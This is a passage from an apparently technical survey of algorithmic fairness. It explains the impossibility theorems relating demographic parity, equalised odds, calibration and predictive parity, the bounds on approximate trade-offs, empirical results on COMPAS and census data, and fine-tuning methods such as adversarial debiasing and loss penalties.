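Chouldechova derived the identity in response to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A positive prediction is a high-risk label, which may lead to a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considered a simple policy with one penalty for low-risk defendants and a heavier one for high-risk defendants. Under this policy, people who would not reoffend get a heavier average penalty in the group with the higher false positive rate, and the gap equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the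 extra penalty. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence and the false positive rates are 20% in one group and 5% in the other, people who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months longer on average in the first group.

Equalised odds and predictive parity can also both hold under unequal base rates in two exceptional cases. The first is a model that makes no false positives. A very cautious employer might select 20 of the 50 qualified people in group a, 8 of the 20 in group b and nobody else. The true positive rate is then 0.4, the false positive rate 0 and the PPV 100% in both groups, even though the model misses most of the qualified people. The second case, as Matsui Smola and Smola note, is a model with no true positives, which would be no use to an employer.

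The cautious model avoids the conflict because predictive parity applies only to the people the model accepts. Among rejected applicants, 30 of 80 in group a are qualified, or 38%, compared with 12 of 92 in group b, or 13%. Sufficiency also requires these shares to match, so the model doesn't satisfy it. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ, a score can meet both separation and sufficiency only if it predicts every person's outcome perfectly.

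### Calibration and equal average scores

A court or bank often receives a score and makes the final decision itself. Chouldechova points out that calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity for that decision, because the scores above the cut-off may be spread differently in each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and both groups have 40 such people. In group a, 30 of them score 0.9 and 10 score 0.6, while in group b, 10 score 0.9 and 30 score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, 82.5% of those approved from group a will repay, but only 67.5% of those from group b.

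Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore studied the scores directly. They asked whether a score could meet three conditions:

- it is calibrated within each group;
- people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

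The two conditions on averages are a weaker form of separation, which requires the whole spread of scores to match.

Calibration fixes a group's average score. Ten people who score 0.7 add 7 to the group's total, and 7 of them are positive, so the total equals the number of members with a positive outcome. The average score must therefore equal the base rate. Let u be the average score of people with a negative outcome and v that of people with a positive outcome. In the example, with base rates of 50% and 20%,

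group a: 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5

group b: 0.8u + 0.2v = 0.2

The conditions on averages require u and v to be the same in both equations. Doubling the first equation gives u + v = 1, and multiplying the second by five gives 4u + v = 1, so u must be 0 and v must be 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every person with a negative outcome must score exactly 0 and every person with a positive outcome must score exactly 1, which is perfect prediction.

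The same thing happens for any two different base rates. A group's average score is u + p × (v − u), so the two groups' averages differ by (p_a − p_b) × (v − u). Calibration requires this difference to be p_a − p_b, so v − u = 1. Demographic parity requires a difference of zero, which leads to a useless model. Stewart, Eva and colleagues showed in 2024 that the conflict doesn't require full calibration, and Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof. The conflict arises whenever each group's average score misses its base rate by the same amount, so making scores slightly too high for everyone doesn't avoid it.

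If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, although the simplest such score gives everyone the base rate. The theorem holds wherever the scores come from, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it applies equally to human judges who estimate probabilities.

A calibrated score can give both groups the same error rates at one cut-off, but not at every cut-off, so the common summary of the theorem, that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates, is too broad. In the example, suppose the people selected from group a score 0.8 and the rest of group a score 0.2, while those selected from group b score 0.5 and the rest about 0.06. These scores are calibrated. A lender that approves everyone above 0.3 makes the same decisions as before, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so its decisions meet equalised odds. The average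 scores still differ, as the theorem requires. Qualified people average 0.68 in group a and 0.41 in group b. If the lender moves the cut-off to 0.6, its decisions no longer meet equalised odds, because it approves the same people from group a but nobody from group b.

A developer can also drop one of the conditions on averages. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found that calibration is compatible with equalising a single error rate across groups. In the two equations above, for example, v can be 0.6 in both groups if u is 0.4 in group a and 0.1 in group b. Qualified people then get the same average score in both groups, but unqualified people get a much higher average score in group a than in group b.

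### Demographic parity and sufficiency

Demographic parity for scores requires each score to be equally common in both groups, and sufficiency requires each score to have the same share of positive outcomes in both groups. Both can hold only if the base rates are equal, because a group's base rate is the average of the positive shares at each score, weighted by how common each score is. For example, if half of each group scores 0.7 and half scores 0.3, and 70% and 30% of people with those scores have positive outcomes, the base rate is 50% in both groups.

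No model can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency when base rates differ between groups. Even a perfect model fails demographic parity, and a model that gives everyone the same score fails sufficiency.

Predictive parity is easier to combine with demographic parity because it depends only on the people selected. An employer could choose 20 of the 100 people in each group, of whom 16 are qualified. The selection rate is then 20% and the PPV is 80% in both groups. But those selected include 16 of the 20 qualified people in group b and only 16 of the 50 in group a, so the true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.32. Among those rejected, 43% of group a and 5% of group b are qualified, so sufficiency fails too.

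### Which exceptions each theorem allows

Equal base rates allow every pair of criteria to hold together. When base rates differ, a pair can hold only in the cases below.

| Pair | Perfect prediction | Useless prediction | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalised odds | No | Yes | None |
| Equalised odds and predictive parity | Yes | No | No false positives, or no true positives |
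| Calibration and equal average scores in each outcome class | Yes | No | None |
| Separation and sufficiency | Yes | No | None |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | No | No | None |

Demographic parity and predictive parity are not in the table because they need no exception.

Kleinberg and colleagues missed one of these cases. They state that when base rates differ, the two groups cannot have equal average scores both overall and within each outcome class. But they can if the score has the same average for positive and negative outcomes, for example when everyone gets 0.5.

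Darlington's 1971 formulas already showed much of this pattern. If the test is useless, r(S,Y) is zero, and the criterion related to separation requires zero correlation between score and group, as demographic parity does. The criterion related to sufficiency divides by r(S,Y), so it requires zero correlation only if the outcome is uncorrelated with the group.

Equal base rates make the criteria compatible but don't guarantee that any of them holds. If half of each group is qualified, a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group a, and rates of 0.6 and 0.4 in group b, selects half of each group. Demographic parity holds, but qualified people in group b are much less likely to be selected than those in group a.

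### The Pokémon theorem

Each of these theorems concerns one pair of criteria, but Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of tests can show that two groups' data are alike, a result they named "gotta catch 'em all" after the Pokémon slogan. A developer therefore can't establish that a model is fair by checking that it passes a long list of compatible tests.

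In their framework, a criterion compares the groups' averages of some quantity calculated from people's data. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for anyone the model selects and 0 for everyone else. Suppose an employer compares applicants' average years of experience. In group a, everyone has 5 years, while in group b half have none and half have 10. Both groups average 5 years, but they are different. Comparing the averages of the squares, which are 25 and 50, would reveal this. But other pairs of groups match on both averages and still differ in some other way.

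A counting argument shows that, for any list of m criteria, a group's makeup can change while all the criteria still hold. Suppose there are m + 2 kinds of people, and the unknowns are the changes in how common each kind is in the group. Keeping every criterion satisfied gives m equations, and keeping the shares' total at 100% gives one more. Such a system, with m + 1 equations and m + 2 unknowns, always has a solution in which at least one share changes.

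The theorem starts from two groups whose data differ and a list of m criteria that they satisfy. It represents each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, constructed so that different data always give different points. Each criterion requires that the two points not differ in one particular direction. A cellar and the attic directly above it, for example, don't differ north–south or east–west. Likewise, if the groups satisfy all m criteria, the line between their points is at right angles to all m directions. Because the points are different, this line has a nonzero length, so the groups violate the criterion that compares them along it.

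The older results, from Darlington, Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, show that certain criteria can't all hold at once. This theorem shows that the groups may still differ even when all the criteria on the list hold. It also applies when base rates are equal, where the older conflicts disappear.

Infinitely many criteria can be enough to establish a fairness condition if they cover every direction. For a score, equal selection rates at every cut-off establish demographic parity, and equal true and false positive rates at every cut-off establish separation. But a developer who tries to establish any two of demographic parity, separation and sufficiency faces a conflict between them. Matsui Smola and Smola therefore describe their theorem as the source of the classical impossibility results. That seems to overstate the theorem's role, since each of those results can be derived without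 it in a few lines of algebra.

They also tested how much a checklist can miss in practice, using census income data, records of defendants and a larger set of income data from California. They adjusted the groups in each dataset until the average of every input feature matched exactly, but could still distinguish the groups in all three with a statistical test. In another experiment, they used the most informative general-purpose criteria they could construct. They needed 12 criteria on the census data, 2 on the defendants' records and 30 on the Californian data to reduce the remaining difference between the groups to 10%.

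The remaining difference may not matter, because the theorem applies to any difference between the groups' data, including differences that nobody would call unfair. Men and women may live at different distances from an office, for example, and a criterion that compared those distances would be violated even if the employer ignored them. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that how much a difference matters depends on the application. They also note that a limited family of criteria can be checked completely. If a dataset has ten numerical features, comparing the groups' averages for each feature covers every criterion that is a weighted sum of those features. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it isn't evidence that any particular model is unfair.

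### Features that meet both demographic parity and equalised odds

Matsui Smola and Smola also proved that fair features carry no predictive signal when base rates differ. They define fair features as a representation Z that meets both demographic parity and separation, so that every classifier on Z meets both demographic parity and equalised odds.

The proof is the earlier one for decisions, applied to each value z of the representation. Under separation, the share of people with that value depends only on the outcome, so in group g

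P(Z = z | G = g) = P(Z = z | Y = 0) + p_g × [P(Z = z | Y = 1) − P(Z = z | Y = 0)]

Demographic parity requires the left side to be the same for both groups. Since p_g differs, the expression in square brackets must be zero. Every value of Z is then equally common among people with positive and negative outcomes, and no classifier can use Z to tell them apart.

This impossibility holds even for a single task with known outcomes, whereas the theorem of Lechner and colleagues concerned equalised odds for two different tasks. Matsui Smola and Smola say that it "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". Whether it does depends on what people usually want from fair features. Zemel and colleagues asked only for demographic parity, and Madras and colleagues designed each adversary for one criterion at a time. A developer can still build a useful representation that meets either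 criterion, but not one that meets both exactly.

All of these results concern group statistics, and the new theorems cover only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola leave out causal fairness, which concerns whether a person's group membership affected the decision. The psychologist Anne Anastasi described this limitation in 1961, writing in a passage quoted by Hutchinson and Mitchell that a test score cannot show the origin of the behaviour it reflects.

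They also leave out individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In the example of 200 applicants, the model meets equalised odds by selecting 16 of the 20 qualified people from group b. If two of those 20 had submitted identical applications, the model could select one at random and reject the other without changing either group's error rates.

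## Theory: how much must be given up when criteria hold only approximately

Few people would object if a lender approved 30% of one group and 31% of another. The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, so they don't show how much a lender who tolerates small gaps must give up. Later results quantify the unavoidable loss, which in many of them is proportional to the difference in base rates (0.3 in the running example of 200 applicants).

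### What demographic parity costs in accuracy

A model's selection rate in a group can differ from the group's base rate only if the model makes mistakes. If it selects 40 people from a group in which 50 are qualified, it must have missed at least 10 of them. The distance between the selection rate and the base rate is therefore at most the group's error rate, meaning the share of its members for whom the prediction is wrong. Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate, which cannot be close to two base rates that are far apart. Adding the two distances gives

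error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ |p_a − p_b|

Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon published this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2022). In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.3. An employer could select 50 people from each group and make all 30 mistakes in group b, or select 35 from each and make 15 mistakes in each. If parity holds only approximately, the minimum falls by the remaining gap in selection rates, so a gap of 0.1 lowers it to 0.2.

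The bound applies to the sum of the two error rates, and overall accuracy may suffer much less. If group b makes up a tenth of all applicants and every mistake falls on it, the overall error rate is only 3% even though the error rate within group b is 30%.

Equalised odds has no such minimum, because a perfect model satisfies it. An imperfect model that meets equalised odds does lose accuracy, however, if the developer also tries to narrow the gap in selection rates. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that for such a model

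overall error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap)

where p is the share of positive outcomes in the whole population. In the example p is 0.35 and the selection gap is 0.18, so the error rate must be at least 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The model's actual error rate is 0.2. Closing the selection gap completely would raise the minimum to 0.35, which is the error rate of an employer who rejects everyone.

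### Trading one gap for another

A real model will usually violate both demographic parity and equalised odds to some extent. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola proved that the two violations together cannot be too small:

selection gap + error gap ≥ |p_a − p_b| × |TPR − FPR|

The error gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate (TPR) or in false positive rate (FPR), whichever is larger. TPR − FPR measures how informative the decision is. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose decisions are unrelated to the outcome. The bound holds with either group's value of TPR − FPR.

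In the running example, where the error gap is zero, both sides equal 0.18. No model this informative could have a smaller total.

The proof extends the earlier equation for selection rates to models whose error rates differ:

difference in selection rates = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b) + p_a × (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a) × (FPR_a − FPR_b)

The last two terms are a weighted average of the differences in error rates, so they can offset the first term by at most the error gap.

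The employer can still choose which gap to have. Suppose it selects 31 of the 50 qualified people in group a and 1 of the 50 unqualified ones, and leaves group b as before. Both selection rates are now 32%, so demographic parity holds. But group a's true positive rate has dropped from 0.8 to 0.62 and its false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.02. Each now differs from group b's corresponding rate by 0.18, so the total hasn't changed.

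To reduce the total, the employer has to use less information. It could reject half of all applicants at random before looking at their files. The true and false positive rates would then fall to 0.4 and 0.1 in both groups, and the selection rates to 25% and 16%, a gap of 0.09. The decisions would be half as informative.

Adding the two gaps simplifies the mathematics, but it treats a percentage point of one as equal to a percentage point of the other. An employer or a court might reasonably care much more about one gap than the other.

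### The best trade-off on three datasets

How close a real model can come to this limit depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola find the best available trade-off with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

They first train a model, then use it to score people who were not in its training data. For each group, the program assigns a probability to each possible cut-off, and each person's cut-off is drawn at random with those probabilities. The group's selection rate, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are therefore averages of the rates at each cut-off, weighted by the probabilities. For each permitted total of the selection gap and error gap, the program chooses the probabilities that maximise TPR − FPR.

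The researchers ran the program on the three datasets from their checklist experiments. They compared men and women in the census income data (Adult), Black and white defendants in the COMPAS records, and white and non-white respondents in the Californian income data (ACS).

| | Adult | COMPAS | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate gap | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Best TPR − FPR in the group that is easier to predict | 0.730 | 0.369 | 0.644 |
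| Best TPR − FPR in the group that is harder to predict | 0.633 | 0.306 | 0.636 |
| Selection gap left by exact equalised odds | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Imposing exact equalised odds did not reduce performance for the harder-to-predict group in any of ten random splits of each dataset. The other group's performance fell, on Adult from 0.730 to 0.633, because its decisions had to become no more informative than those of the harder-to-predict group. The last row of the table follows from the equation for selection rates. The gap is small on COMPAS partly because the base rates are fairly close and partly because the scores predict reoffending poorly.

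When the researchers applied the equalised-odds rules to new people, the sum of the two gaps on Adult and ACS was 1.0 to 1.2 times the theoretical minimum, depending on how they averaged over the splits. On COMPAS it was 1.9 or 2.6 times the minimum, but the dataset is too small to show whether the excess was due to chance.

They also tested three methods for learning fair representations, including the one by Zemel and colleagues. None beat the limit, as the algebra guarantees. Most of the methods fell well short of it, so they allowed more unfairness than their predictive performance required.

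### Calibrated scores with one equal error rate

Scores obey a similar limit. Let u and v again be a group's average scores for people with negative and positive outcomes. If scores are calibrated in both groups, the algebra in Matsui Smola and Smola implies that at least one of these averages must differ between the groups by

|p_a − p_b| × (u + 1 − v)

or more. The expression in brackets measures how far the score is from perfect prediction. With the calibrated scores from the running example, u is 0.32 and v is 0.68 in group a, so the minimum is 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.19. If the base rates differed by only 0.05, the minimum would be about 0.03. A small violation is therefore enough when the base rates are close or when the predictions are nearly perfect.

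Pleiss and colleagues looked for the best way to keep calibration and give up only one of the two conditions on averages. Their method leaves the disadvantaged group's scores unchanged and makes the other group's scores worse by replacing a random share of them with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the base rate is a correct estimate for people chosen at random from the group.

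For example, suppose that qualified people have an average score of 0.68 in group a and 0.6 in group b. Giving everyone in group a the score 0.5 would lower that group's average to 0.5. To lower it to 0.6 instead, the employer has to give the score 0.5 to about 44% of group a, since 0.56 × 0.68 + 0.44 × 0.5 is about 0.6.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors if the disadvantaged group's scores can't be improved. They were unhappy with their solution because it helps nobody in the disadvantaged group and a random draw decides whose information the employer ignores. A fairer way of choosing those people might exist, but it would not reduce the number of errors.

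Sometimes the two groups can't be matched even by making one group's scores worse. In the running example, qualified people score 0.68 on average in group a and 0.41 in group b. The average for qualified people in group a can't fall below 0.5 without breaking calibration, so the employer can't lower it to 0.41.

The same thing happened when Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the average scores of COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend. On the Adult dataset, they could equalise the average scores of men and women with high incomes, but doing so widened the gap between men and women with low incomes. Only a heart disease dataset needed little change. There they equalised a weighted total that counted a missed case three times as much as a false alarm, and where middle-aged and older patients started out almost equal. They concluded that it may be better to choose either calibration or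 equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, were more hopeful. They require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for the decisions based on them. A lender, for example, approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. If a bad loan costs k times as much as a missed good one, the best cut-off is k / (k + 1).

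They showed that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores and a given cut-off exactly when, in each group, the share of people with a positive outcome is at least the cut-off among those selected and below it among those rejected. The decisions in the running example meet these conditions at any cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.5.

If a bad loan costs a lender twice as much as a missed good one, the lender's cut-off is two thirds. This is too high, because at least two thirds of the people selected from group b would have to be qualified, and only half are. If the true positive rate stayed at 0.8, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 in both groups. That would require a better model, and Reich and Vijaykumar stress that more informative data make their two conditions easier to meet.

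Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removed the differences in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. This does not contradict the failure on the same data described above, because Pleiss and colleagues wanted equal average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar wanted equal error rates at one cut-off. In a lending application, their method produced more profit for the lender and more loans for creditworthy people than leaving sensitive features out of the data. That comparison does not show what the lender loses relative to using all the data with no fairness condition.

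Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. Predictive parity still fails, and the decisions differ from the most accurate ones. The scores may also have to be coarse. If everyone selected from group b gets a score of 0.5, a lender cannot see that some of them are much better risks than others. A lender with access to other data might find this out and then depart from the intended decisions.

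### Keeping every gap small

Instead of choosing which criterion to drop, a developer can try to keep the violations of all of them small. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a way to do this for a finished model, mostly at LinkedIn. They sort the scores into bins and calculate, for each group, the probability with which a person in one bin should move to another. The aim is to move people as little as possible while keeping three gaps within chosen tolerances in every bin:

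- the share of each group in the bin, for demographic parity;
- the share of each group's positive and negative cases in the bin, for equalised odds;
- the share of people in the bin with a positive outcome, for sufficiency.

The program can also forbid long moves, and it prevents bins with higher scores from having lower success rates. The sufficiency condition is difficult to handle because it compares ratios whose numerators and denominators both change with the moves. Hsu and colleagues approximate it with integer variables, which lets a solver search for the best overall solution. They report that this reduced all three kinds of violation with little loss of performance.

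Small gaps allowed by a tolerance for each bin can add up to a large one. With ten bins and a tolerance of two percentage points, the share of group a's members in each of the top five bins could be two points higher than group b's, and the share in each of the other bins two points lower. A cut-off halfway up the scale would then select a share of group a ten points higher than that of group b. The program also moves people at random, so two applicants with the same original score may end up with different ones. A solver can find the least bad compromise, but it cannot avoid the lower limits above.

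### The case that the conflict is mostly theoretical

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorems have made people too pessimistic. They point out that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may be satisfied with differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points.

They first replaced predictive parity with equal accuracy and derived a formula for how many combinations of error rates are acceptable. If each gap may be as large as t and the base rates differ by d, the acceptable share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates is

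4t/d − 4t²/d²

This is 75% with a tolerance of 0.05 and a base-rate gap of 0.2, and 56% with the running example's gap of 0.3. The figures are high partly because equal accuracy does not really conflict with equalised odds. Any model whose false positive and false negative rates are equal, such as 0.2 in the running example, can meet both exactly. The count also includes useless models.

The harder case combines equalised odds with predictive parity. Bell and colleagues restricted every rate to whole percentages and used a solver to count the combinations that are arithmetically possible. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates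 were near 50%, and somewhat more common when the positive predictive value was high.

Such solutions exist in the running example, even with base rates of 50% and 20%. Suppose the employer is cautious and selects 27 qualified and 3 unqualified people from group a, and 11 qualified and 1 unqualified from group b.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 54% | 55% | 1 |
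| False positive rate | 6% | 1.25% | 4.75 |
| PPV | 90% | 91.7% | 1.7 |

All three gaps are under 5 points, but the employer misses nearly half of the qualified applicants, and an unqualified person is almost five times as likely to be selected in group a as in group b. This multiple does not shrink as the model improves, because by Chouldechova's identity it stays close to 4, the ratio of the groups' odds of being qualified. A better model only makes the selection rates for unqualified people small enough that the difference between the groups is within the tolerance.

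### What the experiments on real data show

Bell and colleagues recognised this problem and used ratios in their experiments, requiring each rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. They took data on Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, and US residents in a census survey. They combined the outcomes in these datasets with attributes such as sex, race and education to get 32 cases.

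For each case, they asked whether a list of a given length could pass the tests for false positives, false negatives and PPV without lowering PPV below 70%. At least one list length worked in 29 of the 32 cases, and every length worked in 15. They concluded that fairness on several criteria is "much more attainable than previously believed".

However, the solver chose the lists knowing everyone's true outcome. The experiments therefore show that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find it from the information available before the outcomes are known. Bell and colleagues say that finding such models remains an open problem.

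Most of the base-rate gaps were also small, below 10 percentage points in 24 of the 32 cases and below 5 in 15. Of the eight cases with larger gaps, only one allowed every list length.

Even a small gap between two groups' rates of the positive outcome can be too large when the outcome is rare, because Chouldechova's identity depends on the ratio of the groups' odds. On the Ukrainian-language exam, 4.3% of women and 10.7% of men had the positive outcome, an odds ratio of 2.7, and no list passed. For income, the rates were 35.8% and 47.1%. That gap is nearly twice as large, but the odds ratio is only 1.6, and lists of every length passed.

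The most striking success was on the diabetes data, where lists of 5% to 10% of the patients passed even though 90% of women and 45% of men had the positive outcome. They passed mainly because the test for false negatives uses the ratio of the two groups' rates. A short list misses most of the people at risk in both groups, so both false negative rates are close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. Rates of 85% and 95% pass easily, although the list then includes 15% of the people at risk in one group and only 5% in the other.

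Chouldechova's identity implies that any list that passed on these data had to include at-risk men at roughly three times the rate of at-risk women, at least. Such a list would have badly failed equal opportunity stated as a ratio of true positive rates.

Bell and colleagues offer a different explanation for the success of short lists, but it cannot account for these results, because the experiment held PPV at 70% for every list length. They correctly note that a calibrated model that selects fewer people selects those with the highest scores, which raises PPV and makes the criteria easier to combine. When they allowed a PPV of 85%, only one of the three failed cases became possible for short lists.

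They also divided the people in the US survey by race and sex together. The largest gap in base rates for income rose from 20 to 30 percentage points, and the longest acceptable list shrank from 50% to 35% of the sample. For two other outcomes, the acceptable range was wider than for race alone, so the ranges probably depend a good deal on how the groups are compared.

The optimistic reading holds when base rates differ by a few percentage points and the outcome is common. The theorems then give a lender little reason to abandon equalised odds or predictive parity. With base rates like those in the running example, whether it holds depends heavily on the tolerance and on whether the tolerance applies to differences or ratios.

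### Measuring disparity as a ratio

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues for measuring disparities between groups as ratios rather than differences. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second case one group's error rate is twice the other's. Ratios also match some official standards, such as the US four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates.

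Than's main result concerns a single criterion, equal error rates, and does not depend on base rates. Suppose that even the best possible model makes mistakes on a share m of group b, which is a share w of the population. If the error rate outside group b is r times the rate inside it, then

overall error rate ≥ m × [w + (1 − w) × r]

Than states a slightly weaker version, but the version here follows from the first line of the proof. If m is 10% and the groups are the same size, equal error rates require an overall error rate of at least 10%, however easy the other group is to predict. Allowing the other group half as many errors lowers the minimum to 7.5%. As with the linear program, equality can require worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict.

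The same inequality holds if m is the lowest error rate that a particular kind of model can achieve. If a developer uses a frozen representation that describes group b poorly, m will be high. Collecting more labelled data of the same kind won't bring the error rate below m, but better features or a more flexible model might.

Than presents demographic parity and equalised odds as special cases, but the theorem doesn't limit them in this form. If false positives are the only cost, a model can avoid them by rejecting everyone, so m is zero. It is also zero if false negatives are the only cost, because a model can accept everyone.

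Another theorem covers learning from a limited sample when a perfect and fair model exists. Disparity here is one group's error rate divided by the other's, or by a chosen minimum if the other's is smaller. For any training method, there is a task on which this ratio averages at least 1/4. Equal error rates above the minimum give a ratio of 1, so the 1/4 lower bound is not evidence of unfairness.

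Than also concludes that strict fairness in this sense may require exponentially more data, but the proof doesn't support this. It uses a task with at least twice as many unrelated cases as training examples, so any method has to guess on at least half of the cases and will make many errors whether or not it is required to be fair.

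## Fine-tuning methods that condition on the outcome

Despite these limits, a developer who knows the outcome and the group for each training example can reduce an equalised-odds gap during fine-tuning, either by adding a term to the loss or by changing how much each example counts. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters in small steps, each using a batch of examples.

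### An adversary that guesses the group

Zhang and colleagues train two models together. The predictor estimates the outcome, and the adversary estimates each person's group from the predictor's score. Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's. Each update has three steps:

1. The predictor scores a batch of people.
2. The adversary estimates each person's group, and training adjusts the adversary's parameters to lower L_A.
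3. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters to lower L_P and raise L_A.

The third step is the difficult one, because a change that lowers L_P may lower L_A as well. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so ordinary training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to ∇L_P. Zhang and colleagues move them in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − (the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

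where a larger α puts more weight on fairness. Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the middle term, the expression is (2, 4). Training would lower the first parameter, which would make the adversary more accurate. With the middle term it is (−1, 4), so training raises the first parameter and makes the adversary less accurate. It also lowers the second parameter, which reduces L_P by more than the first change increases it.

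If the adversary receives only the score, this training pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the target becomes equalised odds. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the model selected 50 people from group a and 32 from group b, with the same error rates in both groups. An adversary that receives only the decisions can predict group a for everyone selected and group b for everyone rejected. It will be correct for 118 of the 200 people, compared with 100 if it guesses blindly. Training would therefore keep changing the model, even though the model already meets equalised odds.

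Now suppose the adversary is also told which applicants are qualified. Of the 70 qualified applicants, 71% belong to group a. The share is the same among those the model selected (40 of 56) and those it rejected (10 of 14). Among unqualified applicants, group a's share is 38% whether the model selected them or not. Once the adversary has the outcome, the decisions don't help it predict the group, so it does not cause training to change the model.

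Zhang and colleagues' proof generalises this. Let H(G | Y) be the lowest average loss an adversary can achieve when it predicts the group from the outcome alone. If the best possible adversary still can't get below H(G | Y) when it also receives the score, then the score is independent of the group among people with the same outcome, which is equalised odds. When the adversary doesn't receive the outcome, the benchmark is H(G), the lowest average loss it can achieve using only the groups' sizes. If the best possible adversary can't get below H(G) when it receives the score, the score satisfies demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with a positive outcome.

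The proof assumes that both models converge, which is hard to achieve. In early attempts, the predictor often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results by increasing α during training while reducing the step size. The design of their adversary may have contributed to the problem. It multiplies the outcome by a version of the score, so the adversary can hardly use the outcome when the score is near 0, although the theory requires that it always can.

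In a test on the census income data, the method lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression model from 86.0% to 84.5%. Logistic regression is a much simpler model than a fine-tuned network.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates fell from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, and the gap in false positive rates from 6.7 to 0.5. But the model identified only 2 more of the 590 high-income women in the test data. The true positive rates converged because it missed 222 more high-income men. The false positive rates converged because it wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women and 164 fewer men.

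### A penalty on differences in loss

A developer can also penalise the gap directly, without a second model. The method in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* sorts each batch by outcome and group, calculates the average loss in each of the four resulting cells, and adds a penalty for differences between groups:

L = L_CE + λ × Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For each person, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. L(y, g) is its average among people in group g with outcome y, and L(y) is its average among everyone with outcome y. The sum covers every combination of outcome and group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two groups, the penalty for each outcome is the difference between the groups' average losses. Training adjusts the parameters to lower L.

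Suppose a batch contains eight applicants, two in each cell.

| | Scores | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group a | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Qualified, group b | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Unqualified, group a | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Unqualified, group b | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.22 |

The ordinary loss is 0.30, the average of all eight. The sum of the differences is 0.44, all of it from the qualified applicants. If λ is 0.1, the total is 0.30 + 0.044, or about 0.34.

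The penalty changes how much each cell counts. Each cell starts with a weight of 0.25 because it holds a quarter of the batch. With λ = 0.1, the weight of qualified people in group b rises to 0.35 and that of qualified people in group a falls to 0.15. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25. With a negative weight, training makes predictions worse for qualified people in group a.

Equal losses also don't guarantee equal true positive rates. Suppose two qualified people in group a score 0.9 and 0.4, and two in group b both score 0.6. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, so the penalty is zero. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model selects half of the qualified people in group a and all of those in group b.

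The researchers tested the penalty on two text tasks. In the first, a classifier decides whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the groups are tweets in African American English and tweets in Standard American English. In the second, a classifier predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography in the Bias in Bios dataset, and the groups are men and women. In both tasks, the researchers froze a pretrained language model (BERT for the biographies) and trained only a small network on top, so they did not test full fine-tuning.

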